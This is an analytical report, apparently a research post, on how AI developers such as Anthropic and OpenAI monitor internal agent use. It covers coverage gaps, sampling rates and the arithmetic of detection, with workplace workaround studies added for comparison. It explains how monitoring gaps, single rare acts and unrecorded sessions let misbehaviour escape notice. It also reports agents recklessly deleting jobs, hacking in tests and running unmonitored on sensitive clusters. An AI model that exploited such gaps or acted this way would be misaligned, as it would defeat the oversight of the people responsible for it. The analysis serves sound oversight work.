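Anthropic applied these rates to "most internal users", which is vaguer than the "more than 90% of employees" in the earlier reports. The two phrases may describe the same people, but "most" would also be true at 60%. "Users" could also include contractors or automated accounts. Anthropic added that the setup covered the majority of agent use but not all of it. The April update gave outsiders much better information about how heavily the company sampled, but less about whom it left out. Anthropic revised the document three days later, but its changelog lists no change to this part.

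Anthropic wrote that its offline monitoring also covered only a minority of the work that agents do in sandboxes. It did not cover most evaluations or reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. Training had its own monitors, and Anthropic logged all of the reinforcement learning and most evaluation runs, so staff could search the records later, as they did after the hacking tests.

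That exclusion matters for staff use because researchers often remove safeguards to run evaluations, so some of the use with the fewest guardrails was in an area that the offline monitoring mostly did not cover. On 31 August Anthropic said it had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, in its work on containment and monitoring. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for the rest it had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

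### What had changed by August

The August risk report covers events up to 15 July, according to thezvi. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* reproduces sampling rates that are unchanged from April. Anthropic had moved the monitor that reads prompts to a newer model, Opus 4.8, which may have improved recall but would not affect coverage. Researchers were still reading about 50 trajectories a week.

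The August account also reports coverage in a different unit. In April, Anthropic wrote that the monitor covered the majority of prompts from the common scaffolds. In August, it gave the figure as roughly half of the tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Coverage may not have fallen, because prompts vary greatly in length and a monitor can cover well over half of them but only half of the text. The company may also have measured more carefully the second time. An outsider would need both measures for both dates to tell whether coverage improved or declined.

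The August table describes the lightest sampling, the 0.02% check on remaining traffic, as inconsistent, so it was less regular than the April description had suggested. At one exchange in 5,000, the check was never likely to catch an isolated incident. But a small random sample of everything gives a company a chance of noticing a whole category of use that its other monitors miss, and inconsistent sampling makes this less likely.

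At a fixed sampling rate, a monitor checks more exchanges as total use grows, but people still read a fixed 50 trajectories a week. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic described both Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 as "heavily" used inside the company for coding and agent work. If total use rose between April and July, people were reading a smaller share of it by July. That isn't necessarily a failure, since a better monitor can send researchers better cases, but the weekly number alone isn't enough to establish that human oversight kept pace.

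In August, Anthropic admitted that its monitoring missed some employees and some use on sensitive clusters, but it did not say what percentage was missed. At the end of the month, it announced wider monitoring, again without giving a percentage, and described the new scope as "most other forms" of internal agent use with frontier models.

### OpenAI's 99.9%

In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors its internal coding agents. The company said it checked 99.9% of internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what users or developers want. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models. It received everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool use and chain of thought. The more serious cases went to a person for review within 30 minutes.

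A model might overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. OpenAI staff acknowledged this risk and said they check every session several times with different monitors, including older models.

OpenAI reported much higher monitoring coverage of coding agents than Anthropic did. The closest comparison is between OpenAI's 99.9% and the roughly half of scaffold tokens that reach Anthropic's monitor for prompts and responses, since both monitors receive the request as well as the result. Anthropic's other monitor narrows the gap by checking every extended-thinking response from the common scaffolds for most users, but it does not receive the employee's request. This may matter little when an agent goes beyond its instructions and writes about doing so, but it matters more when the instructions themselves are the problem.

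The unmonitored remainder was less than 0.1% of traffic. OpenAI said it came mainly from "bespoke or local setups" and that it was working to close the gap. Such setups would include tools that staff had built for a particular purpose and agents running on an employee's own machine. Many of these sessions may be trivial scripts, but researchers also use custom setups to try unusual things, as with Anthropic's experimental agents in 2025. The unmonitored sessions could therefore account for a larger share of the risk than of the traffic.

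The 99.9% figure covers only "coding traffic", which is a much larger limitation. In its ordinary meaning, the term excludes chatbot conversations, work on documents, and questions about biology or company strategy. It probably also excludes much of the work in which models grade other models or generate training data, though some of that runs through code. A researcher who questions a helpful-only model about pathogens may never use a coding agent. OpenAI could monitor such sessions thoroughly by other means, but the 99.9% figure isn't evidence that it does.

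OpenAI's later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra lists monitoring of everything the model does. This commitment is broader than one about coding, but it covers only one model. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer percentage for its internal use overall.

The company reported that the monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, along with others that they had not. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but the test was not demanding. Employees report behaviour that they notice and find strange, which should also be the easiest for a monitor to detect. The comparison would omit any incident that both the employee and the monitor missed. It is also a poor test of whether the monitor catches deliberate misuse by staff, since an employee who knowingly uses an agent for something forbidden is unlikely to report it.

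### What other companies have said

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not known to have published comparable figures for the share of internal use they monitor. They may monitor it well and keep the details confidential, or they may monitor very little.

In a 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers which safeguards they required before using a frontier model broadly inside the company. The options included logging all inputs and outputs and keeping them for at least 30 days, analysing all interactions for abnormal activity, and restricting helpful-only models to staff who applied for time-limited access with a legitimate research need. The published answers are from OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (a Chinese developer), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta.

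OpenAI ticked none of these boxes and referred to its answer to an earlier question about safety testing. In that answer, it wrote that models with "Critical" capabilities, the top level in its risk framework, would need additional safeguards during development whether or not it released them. It said it had no such models. The answer commits OpenAI to additional safeguards if its models reach that level, but doesn't cover what the company recorded or checked in 2025.

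Two of the other respondents ticked the time limit on access to helpful-only models, and one of them also ticked 30-day logging. Another wrote that its approach was "nuanced" and "rigorous" and depended on the product, the kind of harm and the use case. None of the answers included analysis of all interactions. In answer to the earlier question, one company said it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, while another said it required the same effort as for a public release.

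These answers are weaker evidence of poor practice than they first appear. The question was about requirements, and a company may do something routinely without requiring it. The question also specified analysis of all interactions, so a company that analysed 95% of them, or a careful sample, could not honestly tick the box. Anthropic's monitoring in 2025 would not have qualified, although the company published details of it. OpenAI's statement about coding traffic came later and covered only one kind of use.

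Only one company ticked the option for logging, which is more worrying because logging is the cheapest of these safeguards and any later investigation depends on it. The survey may understate what companies do here too, since some may keep records for less than 30 days, or keep most records but not all. The answers are from 2025 and may be out of date, but they suggest that one could not assume all leading developers required full logging of internal use.

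### How far an outsider can check

Anthropic has shown some outsiders more than it publishes. For the 2025 report, it gave METR and an internal review team the passages it had removed from the public version, and it included both reviews in the report. In its review of the February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also lists nonpublic evidence it received from Anthropic. A METR staff member spent three weeks testing the monitoring pipeline and found several vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had fixed by April.

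Reviewers with this kind of access can judge whether the company's description is coherent and whether the unpublished parts change how it should be read. To confirm a coverage figure, they would need the monitoring system's records and a separate count of how much use there was. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the text of the August report and had neither. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, had the authority to request an external review of that report. thezvi notes that it had not done so and thinks it should next time.

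Anthropic's technical employees can also read the text that the company removes from public versions of its risk reports. This access is a useful check, because engineers who work on the monitoring are well placed to notice false statements about it. Anthropic withholds some details partly to keep them out of the training data of future models. But the removal is a weaker security measure when employees can still read those details, because the monitoring is supposed to cover their sessions too.

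No outside organisation is publicly known to have confirmed OpenAI's 99.9% figure. The figure is still useful because a leak or an incident could contradict it and embarrass the company. The phrase "most internal users" is harder to contradict because it is consistent with a wider range of facts.

Even an exact number is hard to use if its scope is unclear, as Casar's office found with Anthropic's 141,006 test runs. The coverage figures are hard to compare for the same reason. A percentage of sessions counts a two-minute chat the same as an agent that worked all night, while a percentage of tokens gives most of the weight to the agent.

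### Use that the company doesn't know about

To calculate coverage, a company divides the use that its monitors see by the use that it knows about. It can't include sessions that it has no record of, so these disappear from the calculation entirely. The true figure is the reported one multiplied by the known share of all use:

true coverage = reported coverage × (known use ÷ all use)

Suppose a company reports 99.9% coverage in monitoring its staff's use, but 5% of all use is missing from its records. Its true coverage is 94.9%, and the unmonitored share is about 50 times larger than the company believes. The closer a reported figure is to 100%, the more its accuracy depends on how much use is unrecorded. For 99.9% to be correct to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, unrecorded use would have to be no more than about one session in 2,000.

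The unknown part can be large, as Anthropic's contractor platforms show. The Next Web reported 133 million exchanges on those platforms without filters for biological weapons. Anthropic did not know the filters were missing, so it could not have subtracted these exchanges from a coverage figure. Monitoring for misaligned agents has the same difficulty.

Reported coverage can also fall because a company has discovered use it didn't know about. For example, a company might know of one million sessions and monitor 999,000 of them, then discover an old tool that nobody had connected to the monitor, with 20,000 sessions in the same period. Its reported coverage would drop from 99.9% to 97.9%, even though its position had improved because it could now connect the tool. A rival that never looked for forgotten tools would still report 99.9%, and would rank higher on this measure despite being less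 careful.

More sampling doesn't reveal the missing sessions, because a monitor can sample only the traffic that reaches it. Anthropic's 0.02% check on "all" traffic covers only the traffic its system receives. Adding a second monitor to the same stream of records may improve recall, but it doesn't recover the missing sessions either.

Monitoring can be checked against a total from an independent source. If computing records showed far more use than the monitoring had recorded, someone would have to explain the difference. In its 2025 report, Anthropic proposed regular audits of internal computing use. The company would show technical employees and their supervisors how much model use was associated with each person's account, broken down by model, along with samples of the traffic. Anthropic's main concern was a model running a hidden operation of its own, but the same audit could expose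 an employee's unrecorded sessions or a forgotten tool.

An audit of this kind is best at finding large discrepancies. A hidden agent that runs day and night should stand out against an employee's usual activity. A few unrecorded conversations would be much harder to find in a company whose staff use its models heavily every day, and some kinds of misuse could take only a few conversations.

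## What incomplete coverage does to a safety argument

Companies treat a lack of alerts from a monitor as evidence. If a monitor has read a model's work for months and flagged nothing serious, the company has some reason to believe that the model is behaving well and that staff would find out if it stopped. Anthropic argued along these lines in April 2026. It believed its offline monitoring had enough coverage and recall to produce evidence of egregious behaviour by internal agents for most of the routes to serious harm it considered, though it acknowledged structural gaps in the coverage.

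A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains that once a model is capable enough to cause harm, such a case requires the developer to ensure that all of the model's outputs are safe. The most straightforward way to do this is with a monitoring system that checks every output. Plans for controlling an untrusted model generally assume that every use of it passes through the monitor. The safety case doesn't apply to a session that doesn't pass through it, however good the monitor is.

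Researchers usually test a monitor by giving it transcripts of bad behaviour and counting how many it flags. This measures recall, but it can't reveal incomplete coverage, because the researchers give the monitor every transcript in the test. A company has to measure coverage separately and then work out how recall and coverage combine, which depends on where the gaps are.

### Two gaps of the same size

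Coverage c and recall r are fractions, and k is the number of harmful acts that a person or an agent commits. An act counts as caught if the monitor flags it at any time, even after the damage is done.

Imagine a company whose connection to its monitor is unreliable and drops 5% of sessions at random, whoever is running them. Each act, in a session of its own, reaches the monitor with probability c, and the monitor flags it with probability r, so the chance of catching that act is cr. If the acts are independent of one another, all k of them escape with probability (1 − cr)^k. For this scattered gap:

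chance of catching at least one act = 1 − (1 − cr)^k

Now imagine a second company, where the connection works perfectly for 95% of employees and not at all for the other 5%. If the person responsible is among the 95%, the monitor gets k chances to flag something. If not, it gets none. For this concentrated gap:

chance of catching at least one act = c × (1 − (1 − r)^k)

The part in brackets can't exceed 1, so the result can't exceed c. Both companies can truthfully report 95% coverage. With a recall of 80%, they compare as follows.

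| Harmful acts (k) | Scattered gap | Concentrated gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 95.0% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |

The two companies are equally likely to miss a single act. Over five acts, the company with the scattered gap misses all five in about 1 in 1,250 cases, while the company with the concentrated gap does so in about 1 in 20.

The two companies should also spend their money differently. If both raise recall from 80% to 99%, the company with the scattered gap will miss all five acts less than once in a million cases, but the company with the concentrated gap will still have a 95% chance of catching at least one. The second company needs to connect the missing employees. Raising its coverage to 99% would raise that chance to 99%, even if recall stayed at 80%.

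Most real gaps are somewhere in between, but the documented ones are closer to the concentrated kind. The Next Web reported that all traffic on Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without the biological classifiers for eleven months. When employees opt out of monitoring, or use tools that nobody has connected to it, a whole block of use also goes unmonitored.

Recall can have the same problem. A recall of 80% could mean that the monitor has an 80% chance of flagging any given act, or that it always flags four kinds of act and never flags a fifth. Someone who keeps repeating the fifth kind will never trigger the monitor. If both coverage and recall fail in this all-or-nothing way, the chance of catching anything stays at cr, or 76%, for any number of acts. With 95% coverage and 80% recall, the chance of catching at least one of five acts could therefore be anywhere from 76% to 99.9%.

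Recall also has to be measured across the whole pipeline, up to the point where a person learns of the problem. Anthropic's second stage discarded about 95% of what the first stage flagged, which it has to do so that researchers can read the rest. thezvi observes that this stage also discarded most of the genuine cases in two of the August report's tests. He thinks losses of that size are probably tolerable if they are close to random, but a real problem if they follow a pattern.

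### What silence is worth

The same arithmetic determines how much a company can conclude when its monitor finds nothing. Suppose a manager initially believes there is a 10% chance that one person in the company has committed five harmful acts, with everyone equally likely to be that person. If the monitor finds nothing, the manager can lower that estimate to about one in 11,000 with the scattered gap, but only to about one in 180 with the concentrated gap.

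Nearly all of the remaining probability is that an unmonitored employee was responsible. That chance was 0.5% at the start, and it is still slightly above 0.5% after the monitor finds nothing. A clean record is good evidence about the monitored employees, but people can easily mistake it for evidence about everyone.

Both calculations assume that the manager knows the true coverage, but unrecorded use can make true coverage much lower than the reported figure. thezvi raises a related doubt about Anthropic's claim that it would have noticed serious misbehaviour, because Anthropic found the hacking incidents only after events at OpenAI led it to look.

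### How much a small sample can see

Sampling is a scattered gap that a company creates on purpose, because running a monitor on everything costs money. If the company checks a fraction s of exchanges, and n exchanges contain something relevant, then:

chance that the monitor reads at least one = 1 − (1 − s)^n

Anthropic's monitor read 0.2% of internal traffic that showed signs of tool use outside the common agent scaffolds. At that rate, the chance that the monitor reads at least one relevant exchange is 0.6% if there are three, about 26% if there are 150, and 95% if there are about 1,500. If it flags 80% of the relevant exchanges it reads, a 95% chance of at least one flag requires about 1,870. For agents' actions in the common scaffolds, Anthropic used a rate of 25%, at which 11 relevant exchanges are enough for a 95% chance that the monitor reads one.

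A 0.2% sample of sessions can detect a habit, or a fault that affects many sessions, but it will nearly always miss one employee who asks for something forbidden on a single afternoon.

The formula assumes that the company samples each exchange independently. If it samples whole tasks instead, the monitor reads either all of a task's exchanges or none, and the chance of reading any of a task's 150 relevant exchanges falls from 26% to 0.2%. But the monitor sees the whole of each selected task, which helps when every step looks innocent and only the sequence is suspicious. Sampling individual exchanges covers many more tasks but may capture only a fragment of each.

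A fragment reveals more if the monitor reads prompts, because they repeat the earlier steps of a task. Suppose the monitor samples 0.2% of exchanges, and an agent does something harmful in the 100th of 150. If the later prompts still include that step, 51 exchanges contain evidence of it, and the chance of sampling at least one is about 10%. If the evidence appears only in the response where the agent acted, the chance is 0.2%.

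### Can a company treat missing coverage as lower recall?

In April, Anthropic wrote that its missing coverage was probably "more similar to a fixed reduction in classifier recall" than to a weakness that Mythos Preview would exploit. This corresponds to the scattered formula, which treats a monitor with recall r and coverage c as if it had complete coverage and recall cr.

Anthropic gave two main reasons. First, when it asked Mythos Preview, earlier models and a version with limited refusals to guess the monitoring's most important weaknesses, none mentioned the coverage gaps. A model that doesn't know where the gaps are can't easily target them, though Anthropic conceded that a model with enough awareness of its situation could in principle predict some of them. Second, Anthropic expected that a model that misbehaved once would probably do so again, giving the monitor several chances to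 catch it.

This reasoning is fairly good for a fault in the model itself. Thousands of sessions across the company use the same model, so a general tendency to misbehave should appear in many people's work, and most of those people are monitored. Gaps in monitoring would then reduce the number of sightings without hiding the problem.

#### Would a model misbehave more than once?

The argument that a model would misbehave repeatedly is weaker than it looks. Anthropic considers a model that has n good opportunities to cause harm and takes each one independently with probability p. If the model wanted to act exactly once, it would do best to choose p = 1/n. Even then, when n is large, it would act exactly once only about 37% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the model has about a 63% chance of acting either never or at least twice.

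But "never" accounts for more than half of that 63%. At this rate, the model never acts in about 37% of cases and acts at least twice in about 26%. When it acts at all, it acts again only about 42% of the time. So the calculation doesn't show that one harmful act would probably lead to another, which the monitoring argument requires.

Anthropic adds that a model would be unlikely to choose exactly the right rate. That is true, but it supports the argument only if the model acts too often. If a model acts at three times the right rate, the chance that a first action is followed by another is about 84%. At a tenth of the right rate, it is only about 5%. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate, it tended to act less often than instructed, and without an obvious source of randomness the tested models practically stopped acting. This is reassuring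 about how often a model would attempt harm, but less so about whether a second attempt would follow the first.

Experience gives better support for expecting failures to recur. Mythos Preview mistakenly deleted large numbers of jobs on two occasions, and the three hacking incidents involved six runs. This kind of recklessness comes from how a model approaches difficult tasks, so it should recur whenever the model faces such tasks. The record is biased, though, because repeated failures are easier to find than single ones.

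#### When one person's use is unseen

A model can operate in a monitoring gap without knowing the gap exists. The agents that the unlogged Anthropic employee started on a sensitive cluster were already unmonitored, so they had no need to look for a gap. Further misbehaviour in that employee's sessions would not have given the monitor any more chances to catch it. In the formula for a concentrated gap, a higher k cannot compensate for missing coverage, so Anthropic's argument from repetition fails here even if Anthropic is right about how models behave.

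Some faults may also appear only in unusual conditions. In April, Anthropic wrote that part of the remaining risk came from changes in how staff used the model, for example if they began to rely on a new internal scaffold that brought out new behaviour. Monitoring also tends to be thinnest on new scaffolds, as Anthropic had found with its experimental agents in 2025. If a scaffold's novelty causes both the fault and the gap in monitoring, the misbehaviour is concentrated in unmonitored use.

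The argument from ignorance also fails for a dishonest employee, because someone with an authorised exemption usually knows about it, and it may cover all of their sessions. Anthropic's April assessment did not cover intentional misuse, so it never applied the argument to employees, but a reader could easily extend its conclusion to them. The company acknowledged that its safeguards relied considerably on secrecy. It wrote that they would be somewhat less effective if a competent person planted instructions in a model's training data with detailed knowledge of how to defeat the monitoring, but it thought this very unlikely.

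Anthropic's August report argued that a misbehaving model would probably act several times, that many of those acts would take place where monitors could see them, that the monitors would probably detect at least one, and that the company would then be likely to limit the damage. A concentrated gap in coverage breaks the second step. thezvi is sceptical for another reason, which is that Anthropic already detects and tolerates some misbehaviour, so the dangerous kind would have to look different enough for staff to treat it as a new problem.

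*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of the AI Security Institute's tests. According to the report, Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Allowing a margin for doubtful assumptions is sensible, but it is hard to tell whether raising the rating by one verbal category is enough to account for a coverage gap of unknown size.

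### Weighting coverage by possible harm

In the formula for a concentrated gap, c is the chance that the responsible person is covered. Companies normally publish coverage as a share of traffic or employees. That share equals c only if harm is equally likely to come from every part of the traffic or workforce. Neither number accounts for how bad the harm would be.

A hypothetical company runs 1,000 agent sessions a day. In 950 of them, agents work on ordinary code, where the worst plausible accident would cost $10,000. In the other 50, they work on a cluster that holds model weights, where the worst plausible accident would cost $1 million. The company monitors all the ordinary sessions and none of the sensitive ones, so its coverage is 95% by session count.

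Harm-weighted coverage is the sum of the worst plausible losses in the monitored sessions divided by the sum for all sessions. The ordinary sessions account for $9.5 million and the sensitive ones for $50 million, so the company's harm-weighted coverage is $9.5 million out of $59.5 million, or 16%. If it monitored all 50 sensitive sessions and left out 50 ordinary ones, its coverage by traffic would still be 95%, but its harm-weighted coverage would be 99%.

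The dollar figures are guesses, and a real company's would be too. A fuller calculation would also multiply each loss by its probability, which is even harder to estimate. But the ranking of the two arrangements is less sensitive to these guesses than the percentages are. If the worst accident on the cluster cost only $100,000, the first arrangement would cover about 66% of the possible harm and the second would still cover more than 96%.

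Monitoring can easily miss employees with sensitive access, such as the Anthropic employees who opted out because they handled user data. The unlogged employee had access to very sensitive resources, yet missing all of that employee's sessions would barely have lowered coverage measured as a percentage of company traffic.

Anthropic already weights its coverage roughly by harm, checking agents' actions far more often than ordinary conversation. thezvi objects that a step in which a model uses no tools can still include planning or an attempt to persuade the user. He thinks monitoring should leave no area entirely unwatched, even if nobody can think of anything that might go wrong there, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of review. This removes the absolute limit that a concentrated gap imposes, but slowly. At a rate of 0.02%, it would take nearly 3,500 relevant exchanges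 to have an even chance of reading one.

### Logs that nobody has read

Suppose a company monitors 80% of its sessions, logs another 19% without reviewing them, and has no record of the last 1%. Its monitors can flag problems only in the 80%, but if a tip or an accident later gives staff a reason to search, they can examine 99%. The unread logs therefore help show that the company could investigate a problem, but do little to show that it would notice one.

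A later search can also catch a larger share of incidents than the original monitoring, because staff know what they are looking for and may have a stronger model to help. Anthropic used stored transcripts to find three of its hacking incidents within about a day of starting to look. The main disadvantage of an unread log is that the search starts only when something prompts it, and by then the damage may be permanent.

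The log also has to be intact when the company needs it. A company that deletes records after 30 days can't investigate a gap it discovers after eleven months. Anthropic adds the condition that nobody has tampered with the records, which is reasonable when the suspect is an agent or employee whose wide permissions might allow it.

When there is no log, an investigator may still have the cluster's job history, the changed files and the employee's memory. These can show what happened to the system, and perhaps when, but they are much less useful for finding out what the employee asked for or what the agent had concluded just before it acted. Staff also cannot easily tell whether the incident was the first of its kind, since earlier sessions may have gone wrong without breaking anything that people noticed.

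An unlogged incident also can't be used to test the monitor. Anthropic measured recall partly on transcripts of real reckless behaviour by its models. Staff can run transcripts like these through each new version of a monitor to see whether it flags them. They can't do this for the agent that deleted the jobs, so Anthropic can't directly check whether its monitor would have caught that agent if it had been running.

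## What studies of other workplaces show about workarounds and insiders

A monitoring gap does the most damage to a safety argument when it covers all of one person's work, so it matters who is in the gap and why. AI companies have published little about why their employees avoid controls, but researchers have studied the question for decades in offices, hospitals and nuclear facilities. Studies of everyday rule-breaking have mostly found conscientious people trying to get their work done. Thieves and saboteurs are harder to study because researchers can examine only the ones who got caught.

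### Passwords and patience

In the 1990s, security departments tended to blame careless users for bad password habits. Adams and Sasse challenged that explanation in *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999). They collected 139 answers to a web questionnaire, about half of them from employees of one technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm.

Half of the respondents said they wrote their passwords down. According to a footnote, the other half left the question blank, so 50% is a minimum. One employee said he wrote his down because he had to change it every month. Companies require regular changes to limit the damage from a stolen password, but Adams and Sasse concluded that requiring them made security worse overall, because people chose simpler passwords and disclosed them more often.

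The technology company insisted on individual passwords partly so that it could trace actions to the people who took them. Most users had never considered that anyone might track them. The only one who had thought of it used colleagues' passwords for certain transactions, so that the colleagues would be blamed if something went wrong. The company's records of those transactions therefore named the wrong person.

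The security departments made matters worse by telling users as little as possible, on the theory that knowledge of a safeguard helps an attacker. Users had to guess at the risks, often guessed badly, and ignored rules that seemed pointless. The departments took this as proof that users were unreliable and imposed stricter rules. At the construction firm, by contrast, where the threats were obvious, people took excellent care of their own passwords.

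Anthropic's safeguards also rely partly on secrecy. But its technical staff can read the unpublished parts of its risk reports, so they may have less need to guess what a control is for.

For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or didn't follow security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits that employees experienced or expected for themselves. The "budget" is the limited effort a person will spend on security before starting to cut corners. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a slide deck summarising the idea, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it accumulates over tasks. An employee may therefore skip a thirty-second check because of the ten checks before it. Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest this mechanism,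 but not to work out how large the budget is or how much it varies between people.

### Employees who make their own rules

A larger study found that many people who break security rules still care about security. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from “Shadow Security”*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational organisation in the United States and Britain. All 118 knew that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took steps to protect it. Many of them also described breaking the rules or working around them.

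| What employees described | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security measures blocked their main task | 53 |
| Following the rules slowed their work | 47 |
| They used unapproved practices when a measure blocked them | 43 |
| They found their own solution because IT support was slow | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for systems they rarely used | 37 |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts because access took too long | 13 |

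One interviewee described a new team member who used other people's logins while he waited about four months for access to the systems his job required. He got access shortly before leaving. Another employee, who had no encrypted memory stick, copied files onto an ordinary one and deleted them afterwards. Kirlappos and colleagues call such practices "shadow security", meaning precautions devised by people who take security seriously but think they can't follow the official policy. These precautions can provide very little protection, and the paper lists the memory stick as one example of a false sense of security.

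Colleagues and managers had a lot of influence on how employees handled security. In 57 interviews, people said they had absorbed security messages by talking to their manager or team, but the three managers in the study had received no security training themselves. One employee had learned from others how to get blocked files through the email system. But 20 people said colleagues encouraged them to be careful. On one team, colleagues might turn the screen upside down on a computer that someone had left unlocked.

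These counts are probably too low, because the interviewers did not encourage anyone to confess to breaking rules. The sample could also be unusual, because participants volunteered through a company newsletter, with encouragement from the head of information security, and people with strong feelings about security may have been more likely to reply. The study covers one organisation, so its percentages don't describe offices in general. It is better evidence that loyal employees can still break rules.

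The paper compares shadow security with "shadow IT", in which employees go around the IT department to get the services they want. An office worker who pastes a document into an unapproved chatbot is using shadow IT. Inside an AI developer, the equivalent would more likely be an agent or script that an employee built and nobody connected to the monitor. OpenAI's "bespoke or local setups", which made up most of its unmonitored coding traffic, are the closest published example, although OpenAI did not say they broke any rule.

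### Nurses and barcode scanners

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, but in hospitals researchers have been able to watch staff at work. Many hospitals require a nurse to scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the medicine before giving a dose. The computer compares both with the prescription and raises an alert if they don't match. A nurse can override the alert, or record a dose without a scan, by giving a reason.

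*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in a formal analysis of how the process could fail, and examined a month of override records from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround. Nurses left out a step in seven of them, did a step in the wrong order in one, and added or changed a step without authorisation in the other seven.

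The researchers traced the workarounds to 31 probable causes. Scanners ran out of battery, carts were too big for patients' rooms, and wristbands got wet or chewed. Labels reminding staff to scan the barcode covered some of the barcodes. Twelve of the causes were organisational, such as too few staff or a pharmacy that sent the wrong size of tablet. Koppel and colleagues judged none of the workarounds malicious. Some were deliberate and defensible, as when a nurse gave an urgent medicine without scanning it.

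Nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of the medicines they recorded and 4.2% of the patient checks. These figures don't measure how common workarounds were, because some overrides were the only reasonable response to a broken scanner and some workarounds were never recorded as overrides. For example, nurses saved time by attaching spare copies of patients' barcodes to doorframes, supply cupboards and their own belts. Scanning these copies produced a normal-looking record, though nobody had checked the patient's wristband. The logged reasons were often uninformative too. For roughly three quarters of the medication overrides, the only reason given was that something would not scan.

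Records of how often staff bypass a control can therefore be incomplete. An AI company could count every approved override accurately and still miss a routine that lets staff satisfy the software without doing the check. The barcode system was still useful. In one year at four of the hospitals, it produced 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient that apparently led staff to change what they were doing.

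Direct observation has since produced much higher figures. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) reports on four Dutch hospitals, where observers accompanied 272 nurses giving 5,793 doses and recorded at least one workaround for 62.7% of the doses. The nurses knew they were being watched, but not exactly what the observers were recording. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) describes a similar study in Norway, in which researchers watched 44 nurses give 884 medicines and found departures from policy in more than half of the observations. The American 10.3% and the Dutch 62.7% measure different things in different hospitals, so the difference between them isn't an estimate of how much a log misses.

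Workload was the clearest predictor in the Dutch study. The odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high on wards with six or more patients per nurse as on wards with five or fewer, which would turn a 50% chance into about 85%. The plausible range is wide, from 2.9 to 10.8 times, and busy wards may differ from quiet ones in other ways. Nurses' experience made no significant difference. New nurses should have used workarounds more if the main cause were ignorance, and veterans should have if it were the confidence of long practice. Experience is a poor measure of confidence, but the result makes working conditions a better explanation than the type of person.

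### When an exception becomes the standard

Koppel and colleagues noted that their study may have missed some former workarounds because hospitals had already adopted them as "best practices". *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how this happens. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board, because rubber seals in one of its booster rockets failed in cold weather.

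Engineers had found damaged seals after several earlier flights, although the design allowed for none. Each time, they analysed the problem, decided there was still a margin of safety, and recommended flying. The shuttle kept returning, and they came to expect damage that had once alarmed them. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters objected to launching in the cold, but they were arguing against a standard of acceptable damage that they had helped to establish.

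In Vaughan's account, people at NASA mostly followed the official procedures, and the standard changed through reviews and written justifications. Her account is therefore relevant to authorised exemptions as well as to workarounds. If a team runs an agent without a monitor and nothing goes wrong, its next request is easier to approve, and after a year of such approvals the monitor may look unnecessary.

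A run without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle flew 24 successful missions before the Challenger disaster. If each flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been about 38%. A run without known incidents is even less reassuring for an unmonitored agent, because a shuttle crash is impossible to miss, while an agent can do harm that nobody notices.

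*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes similar habits at nuclear sites. A Russian institute had two radiation detectors, one after the other, outside a vault of weapons-grade material. Work in the next building set off the more sensitive detector every Thursday, so the staff turned it off on Thursdays. Everyone who worked there knew the schedule, including anyone who might want to steal something.

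At the Y-12 nuclear weapons site in Tennessee, guards got used to a new detection system that gave ten times as many false alarms as the old one. They also tolerated cameras that hadn't worked for months. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through four fences and set off several alarms. They then hammered on the wall of a building that held enough uranium for thousands of weapons. Guards inside heard the noise but assumed it was construction, and nobody checked until the hammering had gone on for some time.

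### Trusted people who do harm

When nurses and office workers break rules, it is usually to get their work done. Research on insiders began with theft and sabotage. The *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (2006) is based mainly on cases that CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University, studied with the US Secret Service. CERT's later research also covers unintentional insiders, who cause harm, or make it more likely, without meaning to. An engineer who skips an approval and causes an accident as a result would be one.

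Bunn and Sagan cite a Carnegie Mellon study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Supervisors or colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour beforehand in 97% of the cases, and the organisations had ignored it. The sabotage followed a dismissal, demotion, dispute or other bad event at work in 92% of the cases. In well over half, people in the organisation already considered the insider disgruntled.

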